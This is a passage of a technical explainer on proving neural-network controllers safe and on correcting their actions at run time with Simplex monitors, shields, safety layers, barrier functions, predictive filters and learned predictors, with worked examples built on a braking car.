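*Time to prove selected benchmarks, as reported by Sasaki and colleagues. The double pendulum row is for the less robust of two controllers. The fourth tool, immrax, analysed slightly different versions of the benchmarks.*

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a controller is to verify. CORA verified a quadrotor benchmark with twelve state variables in 33 seconds, but no tool verified the docking benchmark, which has four. In docking, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of this limit. The spacecraft may also start close to the limit, at 0.396 m/s against 0.403 m/s in the worst case, so even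 a slight over-approximation crosses it.

For the pole on a cart, they attribute the difficulty to the high control rate, because over-approximation can build up at each of the 500 steps. CORA succeeded only after each starting range was shrunk to 40% of its original width. With four variables, that leaves less than 3% of the original starting set.

The training method can matter as much as the verification tool. The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but one was trained on sets of possible states instead of single states, and CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as the other.

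Between 2025 and 2026, the benchmarks stayed the same, and the list of solved and unsolved cases stayed essentially the same. The main change was that JuliaReach became faster, cutting the time for one proof from 40 minutes to 14. Engineers are deploying ever larger policies. Pi0.5, the robot model that an AI agent repaired, has billions of weights and works from camera images. The systems in this competition are far from able to produce a closed-loop proof for policies of that kind.

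### What a successful proof covers

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine, a particular set of starting states and specification, and usually a limited period of time. The cruise-control proof covers the five seconds after the car in front starts to slow down, for starting speeds that vary by only 0.2 m/s.

Small changes to the model can reverse the result. In a benchmark that requires a pendulum to swing into a given range of angles, three tools proved that the controller succeeds when it updates its command every 0.05 s. The fourth, immrax, modeled the command as changing continuously and found that the same controller then fails.

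Whether a controller can be proved safe can also depend on assumptions about people. In another benchmark, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot can follow the advice more or less sharply. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the advice safe if the pilot always chooses the middle response, but both found a near collision if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

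A proof can include measurement errors and disturbances if someone supplies a bound on them. If the car's distance readings can be up to 3 m too long, the analysis has to include the resulting late braking, and the proof that the car always stops in time rightly fails. Larger bounds make the sets larger and the proof harder. Only one of the 12 closed-loop benchmarks, a simple model of a car, includes an explicit bounded disturbance, which changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.0001.

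Camera images add another assumption, because no formula gives the image a camera will record in each state. One VNN-COMP benchmark, in which an aircraft uses a camera to steer along a taxiway, replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. The second network's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof for the combined network covers only the images the generator can produce.

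Finally, the verification software may itself contain errors. In a competition between verification tools, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### What a failed proof leaves open

If a computed reachable set includes an unsafe state, the policy may be dangerous or the set may be too large. In the example with x + u, suppose any value above 1.5 is unsafe. Naive interval arithmetic cannot rule out a violation, although the state is always zero after the first step.

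A specific trajectory that breaks the specification shows that a controller is unsafe, so most tools also search for one. In ARCH-COMP, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found such a trajectory for an airplane controller. JuliaReach found its trajectory by starting every variable at its highest permitted value. For docking, simulated runs looked safe, but the computed sets of reachable states grew too large to be useful. In such cases, engineers know only that their tests found no violation.

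### Bounding the probability of failure

Sometimes no useful guarantee can hold in every case. If any braking command might fail to reach the brakes, then in the worst case every command fails and no policy is safe, but an engineer may still want to know how likely a crash is.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduced MOSAIC, an early method for calculating how likely a controller is to operate safely. It requires a known model of the machine, a policy that chooses among a limited number of actions, and the probability of each kind of fault, such as a command having no effect or being carried out twice.

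MOSAIC groups the states into boxes and divides each box into parts where the policy chooses the same action. It then calculates which boxes each action could lead to, with and without a fault. The result is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, where the choice at each step is which part of the box the system is in, rather than which action to take as in an ordinary Markov decision process. MOSAIC always uses the most dangerous part, which gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. If the bound is too high to be useful, MOSAIC divides the boxes further.

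Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, its gap is between 40 and 42 m, and its policy brakes fully. Stopping takes 40 braking commands, each of which has a 1% chance of being lost. From 40 m, a single lost command causes a collision, so the collision probability is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. From 42 m, at least two commands have to be lost, so the probability is at most about 6%. A single box covering the whole range cannot have a bound below 33%, but smaller boxes can have lower bounds.

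Bacci and Parker applied MOSAIC, which bounds the probability that a controller fails, to a pendulum and to a pole on a cart. Later work extended probabilistic verification to policies that sample their actions from a probability distribution. The bounds depend on the fault probabilities, which are difficult to measure for rare faults. The number of boxes needed to cover the state space also still grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

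### Working back from a failed proof

ReachECO, the repair method by Kresse and colleagues, uses the failed proof to find what to change. It works only for controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of box-shaped cells and choose one fixed action in each. The software can then look up the action for a cell instead of bounding a neural network's output, which removes one source of over-approximation. The researchers used networks that can be trained in the usual way but are equivalent to logic circuits. In earlier work, they reported that such networks can match ordinary ones even on a simulated humanoid.

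The method begins with ordinary reachability analysis. When a box of states leads to a violation, the method searches for another action that would avoid the violation. If there is none, it goes back one control step and searches for a safe action there that can be followed by another at the next step. It continues backwards until it finds a safe sequence or reaches the start. It records states from which every action leads to a violation so that it does not search them again.

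Different violations may require different actions in the same cell, so a separate solver looks for one action per cell that resolves all of them while staying close to the original policy. The method then repeats the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect. It always finishes, returning either a controller that has passed the analysis or "unknown". If it tries every available action, it is certain to find a repair whenever the over-approximated sets are precise enough to verify one.

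| Benchmark | State variables | Violations in test runs before repair | Time for repair and proof | Extent of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 controllers | 2 | 12% to 33% | 19 s on average | 12.6% of states |
| Spacecraft docking, 3 controllers | 4 | 0%, 0% and 24% | 15, 23 and 65 min | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells |
| Car among obstacles, 1 controller | 4 | None in 1,000 runs | 42 s | 39 cells |

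*Results of Kresse and colleagues. For cruise control, the method tried only full braking as a correction.*

All nine controllers ended up with a proof. The cruise-control proofs hold for unlimited time, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The docking proofs cover more than 850 control steps, from a larger starting set than the one no ARCH-COMP tool could verify. These proofs are for new cell-based controllers, while the competition uses an ordinary network, so they do not solve its benchmark. But the new controllers earned almost as much reward as the competition's network, so for this task, using a form that is easier to verify reduced performance only slightly.

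The results for the car among obstacles are harder to interpret. The car had no violations in 1,000 test runs, yet the proof failed at the third step. By the earlier formula, 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. The car almost never visits some of the cells that ReachECO changed. The researchers acknowledge that these cells may contain rare dangers, or that the sets may have been too large.

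The backward search takes far more computation when a fault occurs long before the violation. If the car in the running example starts braking at 38 m instead of 40 m, it hits the obstacle about 32 steps after the faulty action. With 11 possible actions at each step, there are more than 10³³ sequences of that length. For cruise control with starting gaps of up to 100 m, a search over 11 actions was infeasible, so the researchers tried only full braking. That shortcut requires knowing in advance what kind of action will help.

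Knowing which states are unrecoverable also makes repair and proof faster. With starting gaps of up to 30 m, they took 163 seconds on average without this knowledge, 29 seconds when the method recorded unrecoverable states as it went, and 3 seconds when it had the exact boundary of those states from the start.

The cruise-control benchmark is also easier than driving on a real road. The car can brake at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so it stops from 20 m/s in two control steps. At the running example's 5 m/s², it would need 40 steps. The vehicle in front never changes speed, and none of the three models includes measurement errors or disturbances.

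The number of cells is another limit. The docking controllers divide each of four variables into 162 intervals, which makes about 690 million cells. Dividing twelve variables the same way would make more than 10²⁶. The method examines only the cells that the sets reach, but the number of those cells also grows as variables are added. The researchers call higher-dimensional systems the most important challenge ahead.

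### Verifying a fallback controller instead

Engineers can avoid many of these difficulties by leaving the policy unverified and proving that a simple fallback controller is safe. The policy may then act freely as long as the fallback could still take over in time. For the car, the fallback is full braking, and proving it safe only requires showing that the gap is at least the stopping distance, v²/(2b). Kresse and colleagues use the same formula as their exact boundary.

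This is a strong reply because the proof no longer involves the policy, which can therefore have billions of weights, work from camera images or be a black box. The fallback can be a formula or a network small enough for today's verification tools. The ARCH-COMP results are much more encouraging for a controller with a hundred neurons than for a large policy.

But the proof must still account for the laws of motion, which are the harder part for many machines. A car can brake to a standstill, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so it needs a fallback that steers it safely among other traffic. There may be no simple formula for the states from which such a fallback works, and computing them again requires tracking sets of states across many variables.

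A simple fallback may also recover from far fewer states than the machine is physically able to. If the car's fallback brakes at only 3 m/s² to protect its passengers, it needs 67 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 40 m. The policy then has to give up control 27 m earlier than necessary, even if it would have braked correctly by itself.

The proof also depends on assumptions about the brakes, the road and the sensors. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the vehicle still collides when the fallback takes over at 40 m. A verified fallback can help only once it has control, so it needs a monitor that detects, from the available measurements, the last moment at which the fallback can still succeed.

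## Correcting actions with a model of the system

A monitor must predict the effect of a proposed action to find the last moment at which a fallback can still succeed. It can predict this with a model of the system, meaning equations or tables that give the next state f(s, a) for each state s and action a. The five main kinds of filter built on such a model are the Simplex design, shields, safety layers, control barrier functions and predictive safety filters. They differ in how much they compute in advance, how gently they correct an action and how strong their guarantee is.

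### Why checking the next state is not enough

The simplest filter would predict the next state and reject the action if that state violates the specification. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 m per control step, so this filter would not intervene until the gap was about 2 m. Full braking would then cut the impact speed only from 20 to 19.5 m/s. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable.

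The filter should instead check whether the next state is recoverable. Predicting one step is then enough, because every recoverable state has at least one action that leads to another recoverable state. Looking further ahead is needed only to determine which states are recoverable, and Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. Explicit methods describe the recoverable states in advance, with a table or a formula such as d ≥ v²/(2b). Implicit methods simulate the fallback controller from the predicted state while the machine is running, and check that the simulated machine stays safe.

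### The Simplex design

In the Simplex design, a monitor switches between the policy and a fallback controller. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback is certain to keep the system safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) allows the policy's action if f(s, π(s)) lies in R and otherwise switches to the fallback. The paper's example is a ground rover whose fallback, like the car's, is full braking.

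If the system is in R and the monitor accepts an action, the next state is also in R. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback takes over while the system is still in R, where the fallback is certain to succeed. The system therefore never violates its specification, as long as it starts in R and the model is correct.

The original design left the fallback in control permanently, so a single bad action ended the mission. If the monitor hands control back as soon as the policy's action passes the check, the machine may switch rapidly between the policy and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter, which they warn can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable. Phan and colleagues avoid most of it by simulating the policy for a number of steps and handing control back only if the monitor would not have to intervene again during those steps.

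A Simplex monitor can also reject good actions, because it judges each action by whether the fallback could keep the system safe afterwards. Suppose a car is changing lanes to pass an obstacle 30 m ahead, and its fallback is full braking. Braking would no longer stop the car in time, so a monitor that assumes the fallback will take over one step later rejects the lane change. But if the policy finished the lane change, the fallback could brake safely in the empty lane.

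*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares implicit methods that handle this case differently. Model predictive shielding simulates one step of the policy followed by the fallback, and accepts the action only if the whole trajectory is safe and ends in a known safe set. A method called gatekeeper tries many switching times and uses the latest one that works, so it can approve the lane change. The paper shows that gatekeeper accepts the policy's action in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others. But gatekeeper has to predict the policy's actions for the whole period before the switch. This is difficult if the policy works from camera images, because the simulation would have to generate the images too.

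### Shields

A shield blocks actions that would lose a game between the controller and the environment. In each state, the controller chooses an action, and the environment then chooses the next state from those the model allows, including states caused by the most harmful gust of wind or patch of ice. The controller loses if the system ever violates the specification.

Software solves the game backwards. It first marks every violating state as losing. It then marks each state in which every action could lead to a losing state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield blocks an action if any of its possible next states is losing.

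Suppose a car moves along a road divided into cells, and the number of cells it covers per step can change by at most one. It covered three cells in the last step and has two free cells ahead of a wall. It must now move at least two cells, which uses up the road, and then at least one more, which takes it into the wall. The state is therefore losing, although the crash is two steps away. With three free cells, the car could move two, then one, then stop, so the shield permits a move of two cells and blocks the other moves.

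*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to connect a shield to a policy. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the policy choose any action and replaces unsafe choices. Within the finite model, either kind keeps the system safe indefinitely. Both block an action only if allowing it would make this guarantee impossible, so they interfere as little as possible.

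The guarantee carries over to a real machine only if the cells and transitions cover everything the machine can do. The method is also limited by the number of states. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, study specifications that increase this number because they limit speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and snap (the rate at which jerk changes) as well as position. On a grid, calculating a speed requires two successive positions, an acceleration three, a jerk four and a snap five. A straightforward shield would store all of these positions. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield can store one fewer, since the proposed action supplies the last position, and that in some games it cannot store fewer than that. In the example above, which limits acceleration, the last two positions are enough.

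They also found a faster way to compute such shields. Their iterative algorithm solves the game for position first, then adds the limits on speed, acceleration and so on, discarding losing combinations at each stage.

| Grid | Limits on speed, acceleration, jerk and snap | Standard method | Direct method | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40 | 4, 5, 7, none | 39.7 s | 1.9 s | 1.4 s |
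| 470 × 120 | 5, 2, 8, 10 | Over 60 s | 48.1 s | 19.1 s |
| 540 × 120 | 5, 2, 8, 10 | Over 60 s | Over 60 s | 24.3 s |
| 540 × 120 | 6, 3, 9, 10 | Over 60 s | Over 60 s | Over 60 s |

*Time to compute a shield for a simulated car on a laptop, from selected tests by Cano and colleagues, who stopped each attempt after 60 seconds. The direct method stores one position fewer than the standard one. The last test also allowed larger moves per step.*

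The last two rows use the same grid. With the tighter limits, the iterative algorithm could discard about 90% of the combinations at the later stages, but with the looser limits it could discard none. It is therefore hard to predict from the size of a problem alone whether a shield is practical to compute. These are also modest problems, with a vehicle on a flat grid and a fixed wall.

Some shields avoid the advance computation by analysing only the next few steps while the machine runs. Könighofer and colleagues point out that this analysis has no guaranteed time limit, so it suits machines that can safely wait for an answer, unlike a car travelling at 20 m/s. Other shields block an action when its probability of staying safe is below a threshold. These shields allow small risks, so they don't give an absolute guarantee of safety.

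### The safety layer

Blocking works well when a policy chooses from a short list of actions. For continuous commands such as a velocity or a force, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a final layer to the policy that moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. It uses a safety signal c, such as a temperature or a position, that must stay at or below a limit C. A small neural network, which they train on recorded steps, estimates how sensitive the signal is to each part of the action. If g(s) is the list of these sensitivities, the predicted signal after the next step is

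c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a.

Because the prediction is linear in the action, the nearest safe action has a simple formula. For a proposed action a₀, it is

a* = a₀ − λ g(s), with λ = max(0, [c(s) + g(s) · a₀ − C] / [g(s) · g(s)]).

If the predicted signal is within the limit, λ is zero and the action does not change. Suppose a ball is at position 0.85 and must not pass 0.9, and each unit of velocity towards the wall moves it by 0.1 in one step. The policy outputs a velocity of 1.0 towards the wall and 0.6 along it. The predicted position is 0.95, which is 0.05 over the limit, so λ is 0.05/0.1² = 5. The layer reduces the velocity towards the wall to 0.5 and leaves the velocity along the wall at 0.6.

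Dalal and colleagues trained the sensitivity network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, then trained policies with the layer in place. In four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship, no violations occurred in any of the ten training runs per task. For comparison, they also trained policies with penalties in the reward instead, and many violations occurred at every penalty setting they tried.

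This result is experimental and is not guaranteed. The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time, and it ignores the maximum force of the actuators. A more serious restriction is that it predicts only one step ahead. Because the spaceship has inertia, Dalal and colleagues had to set its limit 5% of the corridor's width short of the real wall. The car would need a much larger margin. Full braking changes its position after one step by only 2.5 cm, so a layer that limits the gap would need a margin of about 40 m at 20 m/s, and that margin would stop a slow car needlessly early. The formula also predicts that the signal stays the same if the action is zero, but a car that is neither braking nor accelerating gets 2 m closer in one step.

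A better signal solves most of this. Let

h = d − v²/(2b),

the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. At 20 m/s, holding speed for one step reduces h by 2 m, and each 1 m/s² of braking recovers 0.4 m. With a gap of 41 m, keeping h from becoming negative gives the minimum of 2.5 m/s² found earlier. But h is the formula for the recoverable states, so the engineers have to know these before they can choose the signal.

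### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function also uses a quantity h that is positive or zero in safe states and negative elsewhere, but it limits how fast h may fall. The condition is

ḣ ≥ −α h,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h under the chosen action and α is a rate set by the designer. (Many versions replace α h with a more general increasing function of h.) Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Near it, h may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If the system uses the full allowance, h shrinks exponentially towards zero without reaching it.

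The barrier certificate described earlier proves that one particular policy is safe. A control barrier function instead requires that some available action meets the condition in each state, so it can correct any policy. At each step, the filter finds the action a that minimises

½ |a − π(s)|², subject to ḣ(s, a) ≥ −α h(s).

For many machines, ḣ is linear in the action, so the problem is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed this approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

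In *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), Ames, Coogan and colleagues review the theory behind this inequality. Under mild mathematical conditions, any sufficiently smooth controller that always meets the inequality keeps the system in the safe set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system out, the controller brings it back by continuing to meet the inequality. This requires a strong enough action. If the car is 1 m past its limit at 20 m/s, with α at 1 per second, it must brake at 5.25 m/s², which its brakes cannot deliver.

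Choosing h is the difficult part. The gap d alone does not work for the car, because its rate of change is −v however hard the car is braking at that moment, so the condition contains no action to adjust. One remedy is to use a condition on the second derivative of d, which does depend on braking. Another is to choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and define h as the smallest safety margin that would occur during it. For the car, this gives d − v²/(2b) again.

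### The car under two filters

Suppose the gap is 44 m, the car is travelling at 20 m/s, and the policy proposes a deceleration of 1 m/s². The stopping distance is 40 m, so h is 4 m.

A Simplex monitor predicts the state after 0.1 s. The gap will be 42.0 m and the speed 19.9 m/s, so h will be about 2.4 m. Because h is positive, the monitor allows the action.

For the barrier condition, let a be the deceleration. The gap shrinks at speed v while the stopping distance shrinks at va/b, so

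ḣ = −v (1 − a/b) = −20 (1 − a/5).

With α = 1 per second, this must be at least −4 m/s, which requires a ≥ 4 m/s². The filter therefore replaces the proposed 1 m/s² with 4 m/s². If the policy keeps proposing 1 m/s², the next steps are as follows.

| Time | Simplex: deceleration | Simplex: h | Barrier: deceleration | Barrier: h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.0 m/s² | 4.0 m | 4.0 m/s² | 4.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 1.0 m/s² | 2.4 m | 4.1 m/s² | 3.6 m |
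| 0.2 s | 5.0 m/s² | 0.8 m | 4.2 m/s² | 3.2 m |
| 0.3 s | 5.0 m/s² | 0.8 m | 4.2 m/s² | 2.9 m |

Both filters stop the car in time. The Simplex monitor allows two gentle steps, then brakes fully because a third would leave too little room to stop. The car stops 0.8 m from the obstacle. If the monitor returned control whenever it could, the brakes would ease off two seconds later, at just under 10 m/s. Another step at 1 m/s² would pass the check but use up almost all of the remaining margin, so full braking would have to resume. The barrier filter avoids these abrupt changes in braking by raising the deceleration gradually from 4 m/s² to about 4.8 m/s², and the car stops a few centimetres from the obstacle.

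The difference comes from α, not from better information about the road. At 20 m/s with α at 1 per second, the barrier filter stops the car from holding its speed once the gap is below 60 m, while the Simplex monitor allows it down to 42 m. With α at 10 per second, the barrier filter would also allow it down to 42 m, because h could then fall to zero within a single control step. A low α gives smoother braking and keeps more margin for most of the stop, but it interferes with many safe actions.

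### Predictive safety filters

At every step, a predictive safety filter plans a safe sequence of actions. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the filter searches for a sequence of N actions, the first of which is as close as possible to the policy's. Every planned state must satisfy the specification, and the last must lie in a terminal set, a small set of states in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, this can be the set of states in which it has stopped in front of the obstacle. The filter carries out the first action of the plan, then plans again at the next step.

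In the same situation, the predictive filter would accept 1 m/s² twice, as the Simplex monitor does. At the third step it would choose about 2.9 m/s² instead of full braking, because this is the smallest change that still leaves a way to stop. It would then have to brake fully all the way to the obstacle, with no margin left. Making the smallest correction now can therefore force a larger one later.

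This approach needs a formula only for the terminal set, which is much smaller than the set of all recoverable states. But the plan has to be long enough to reach the terminal set. The car takes 40 steps to stop from 20 m/s. A 20-step plan could stop it only from 10 m/s or less, so at 20 m/s the filter would find no acceptable plan, even on an empty road. Each plan also has to be ready before the next command is due. In the roundabout test by Zhou and colleagues, a safety controller that planned in a similar way took 13 times as long as the time available.

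If the filter finds no new plan at some step, Wabersich and Zeilinger let it continue with the rest of the plan from the step before, which still leads to the terminal set. With a perfect model, this keeps the system safe indefinitely. With an uncertain model, the filter surrounds the planned path with a widening band that contains the true path with a chosen probability, and keeps the whole band within the limits. The guarantee then holds with that probability. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a filter fail if it does not allow enough for error.

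### The cost of finding the recoverable states

All five methods must account for the recoverable states, whether through the fallback's region R, the solved game, the choice of safety signal, the barrier function or the terminal set. For the car, one line of algebra is enough to find these states. For most machines, finding the exact set requires solving a partial differential equation, and each added state variable multiplies the computation needed to solve it on a grid. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of a filter that assists racing drivers, still describes building filters for complex systems with many state variables as computationally challenging.

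Engineers therefore often settle for a simpler set that lies inside the true one, even though this means rejecting some safe actions. The car shows how restrictive this can be. Suppose the barrier is linear in speed, h = d − τv, which requires a gap of at least τ seconds of travel. Ames and colleagues use a barrier of this form for following another vehicle. With τ = 2 s, the required gap at 20 m/s is 40 m, which is exactly the stopping distance. But at the boundary, keeping h from falling requires a deceleration of v/τ = 10 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver. To make the rule achievable at every speed up to 20 m/s, τ has to be 4 s. The car then needs a gap of 80 m at 20 m/s, where 40 m would be enough, and 40 m at 10 m/s, where 10 m would be enough. Könighofer and colleagues also criticize linear barrier functions in general as easy to compute but overly conservative.

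Implicit methods don't require a description of the whole set, because they simulate one manoeuvre from one state, which is feasible even with many variables. However, they can identify a state as recoverable only if the chosen manoeuvre works from it. Hobbs and colleagues add that the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the manoeuvre gets longer. They write that computing a larger safe set in advance shortens the manoeuvre that has to be simulated, but that this may be intractable for complex systems with many variables, so these systems have to rely more on simulation.

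Another way to avoid the filter's computation during operation is to use the filter only in training. *CBF-RL* (2025) trained a humanoid robot to climb stairs, using a barrier filter to correct its actions and an extra reward for safe ones, then ran the policy without the filter. This gives up the run-time guarantee, so any fault left in the policy after training reaches the motors.

### When no safe action remains

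The guarantees all assume that the machine starts in a recoverable state. It can leave these states if a disturbance exceeds what the model allows or if something new appears. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s when a crate falls onto the road 30 m ahead. The filter can't prevent the collision, but it can halve the impact speed by braking fully.

A Simplex monitor handles this case correctly without an extra rule, because it rejects the policy's action and the fallback brakes fully. A shield has no permitted action to choose, so its designers must specify a default. The barrier condition requires braking at 7.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver, so an optimisation that respects their limit has no solution. If the software ignores the limit, the brakes deliver their maximum and the car still brakes fully. This works because braking is the only thing the car can do. With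 several actuators, cutting each command to its maximum can produce a different manoeuvre from the intended one.

When the predictive filter cannot find a new plan, it continues with the earlier one. This helps if the world has not changed, but here it would be a mistake, because the earlier plan assumed the road was clear. In their later paper, Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore add a second planning problem that always has a solution. It allows constraint violations but penalises them, and under their assumptions its solutions steer the system back towards states where the ordinary filter works. For the car, such a plan would brake as hard as possible, though it could not reverse a collision.

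*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, lists the basic requirements of a filter, including a fallback for when optimisation fails, up-to-date state estimates, and corrections that the machine can carry out. These requirements are easy to overlook in simulations that always start from a recoverable state.

### Filters on real aircraft and vehicles

The best-documented filter in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects fighter pilots rather than learned policies. It has flown on American F-16s since 2014 and is an implicit Simplex design. Its fixed recovery manoeuvre rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The system repeatedly predicts the path of this manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control and performs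 the manoeuvre.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the manufacturer credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

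Preventing collisions was only the third priority in the design of Auto GCAS, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system does not intervene during landing or mid-air refuelling, or when a component it relies on has failed. To decide how late it should act, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that pilots would not find an intervention a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot thought a single false alarm would make pilots switch the system off.

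*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Guardrails, a filter based on barrier functions, on the VISTA, an F-16 fighter jet modified for research. The filter simulates a fallback manoeuvre from the current state to measure how close the aircraft is to the edge of the recoverable states. It then mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's, giving the fallback more weight as the aircraft nears that edge. Mixing the commands avoids having to calculate how the result of the manoeuvre changes with each state variable, as an ordinary barrier filter would. That calculation takes too much computation for a detailed aircraft model.

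Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the filter kept the aircraft within every limit on acceleration, minimum and maximum altitude, and permitted area, whether the limits applied alone or in combination. It did so even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them, which is a harder test than ordinary flying. But by the reasoning used earlier for rare failures, 14 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% in similar tests.

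Ames and colleagues used barrier functions to keep a small wheeled robot in its lane and at a set time gap behind another robot. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) uses racing as its benchmark because many earlier demonstrations used small or nearly linear systems and kept them well away from their physical limits.

These filters do not depend on how the controller works, so their success with human pilots is good evidence that they could also restrain a learned policy, but weaker evidence that they would work on every machine. Auto GCAS has one reliable manoeuvre, a map of the ground and an aircraft whose behaviour engineers have measured for decades. A robot hand that picks up unfamiliar objects has nothing comparable, and its engineers may have to predict failures using only recordings of past successes and failures.

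## Correcting actions with a learned predictor

MORTAR, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains a neural network on recordings of past runs to predict whether an action will lead to a violation, then uses the same network to search for a better action. It needs no equations of motion and uses only the policy's inputs and outputs, so it works with a black-box policy.

### Recording and labelling the runs

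A good policy rarely fails, so recordings of it contain few failures to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore added random noise to the policy's actions while recording. One policy for inserting a peg into a hole succeeded in 82% of runs without the noise and 43% with it. For each policy, they recorded 5,000 runs of 300 control steps, or 1.5 million state-action pairs.

They then labelled every step of each run with that run's robustness score. Suppose the car in the running example must stay more than 2 m from the obstacle, and noise delays its braking until the gap is 38 m. The car hits the obstacle, so its lowest distance is 0 m and the run scores −2. Every step receives this label, even the harmless ones at a gap of 100 m. In another run, the car also holds its speed at 100 m but brakes fully from 44 m. It stops 4 m from the obstacle, so the run scores +2. Holding speed at 100 m now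 has labels of −2 and +2, which average to zero, while holding speed at 40 m has only the −2. With enough runs, these averages separate dangerous steps from harmless ones.

The trained predictor M takes a state s and a proposed action a, and outputs an estimated score M(s, a) based on what the noisy policy went on to do in the recordings. The original policy makes fewer mistakes than the noisy one, so M may underestimate the original policy's score and raise unnecessary alarms. The labels also cover what happened before each step. If a gripper must eventually reach a target, every action after it reaches the target gets a positive label, even a reckless one.

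### Searching for a better action

During operation, MORTAR accepts an action if M(s, a) is at least a threshold ψ_min, which was 0 in the tests. Otherwise, it looks for a patch p to add to the action by solving this problem:

minimise [M(s, a + p) − ψ_max]²

subject to ψ_min ≤ M(s, a + p) ≤ ψ_max and A_min ≤ a + p ≤ A_max.

The target ψ_max is the average score of the recorded runs plus two standard deviations. Wang and colleagues aim for this value instead of the highest possible score because an extremely cautious action may prevent the robot from completing its task. The limits A_min and A_max keep the corrected action within two standard deviations of the average recorded action and within the range of recorded actions.

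Standard optimisation methods would have to query the predictor too many times, so MORTAR uses the basic iterative method, a common way to create inputs that fool neural networks. The method uses backpropagation to calculate how the predicted score would change with each part of the action, then moves the action a small step in the direction that brings the score closer to ψ_max. It repeats this until the score lies between ψ_min and ψ_max or it has taken three steps.

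MORTAR then multiplies the patch by a fixed factor to avoid abrupt movements and clips the result to the action limits. It does not check the final action with the predictor again. Suppose the car is 41 m from the obstacle and the policy proposes holding speed. The car must brake at about 2.5 m/s² or more to stay safe, and the search correctly finds that 3 m/s² is enough. But if the factor is 0.5, the car brakes at only 1.5 m/s² and is in an unrecoverable state one step later.

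The action limits can cause a similar problem, because emergencies require unusual actions. If braking in the recordings averages 1 m/s² with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s², the limit is 4 m/s². At a gap of 40 m, only full braking at 5 m/s² stops the car, but MORTAR could not select it.

### Tests on a simulated robot arm

Wang and colleagues tested MORTAR on five tasks with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to reach a point, stack one cube on another, insert a peg into a hole, balance a ball on a tray, and catch a ball. For each task, they trained one policy with the algorithm PPO and another with a related algorithm, TRPO. They also tested three of the tasks under a stricter requirement.

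| Task | PPO alone | PPO with MORTAR | TRPO alone | TRPO with MORTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point reaching | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Point reaching, strict | 66% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Cube stacking | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube stacking, strict | 86% | 92% | 80% | 83% |
| Peg in hole | 82% | 86% | 92% | 98% |
| Ball balancing | 98% | 99% | 100% | 93% or 100% |
| Ball balancing, strict | 21% | 29% | 99% | 99% |
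| Ball catching | 100% | 100% | 97% | 99% |

*Success rates reported by Wang and colleagues.*

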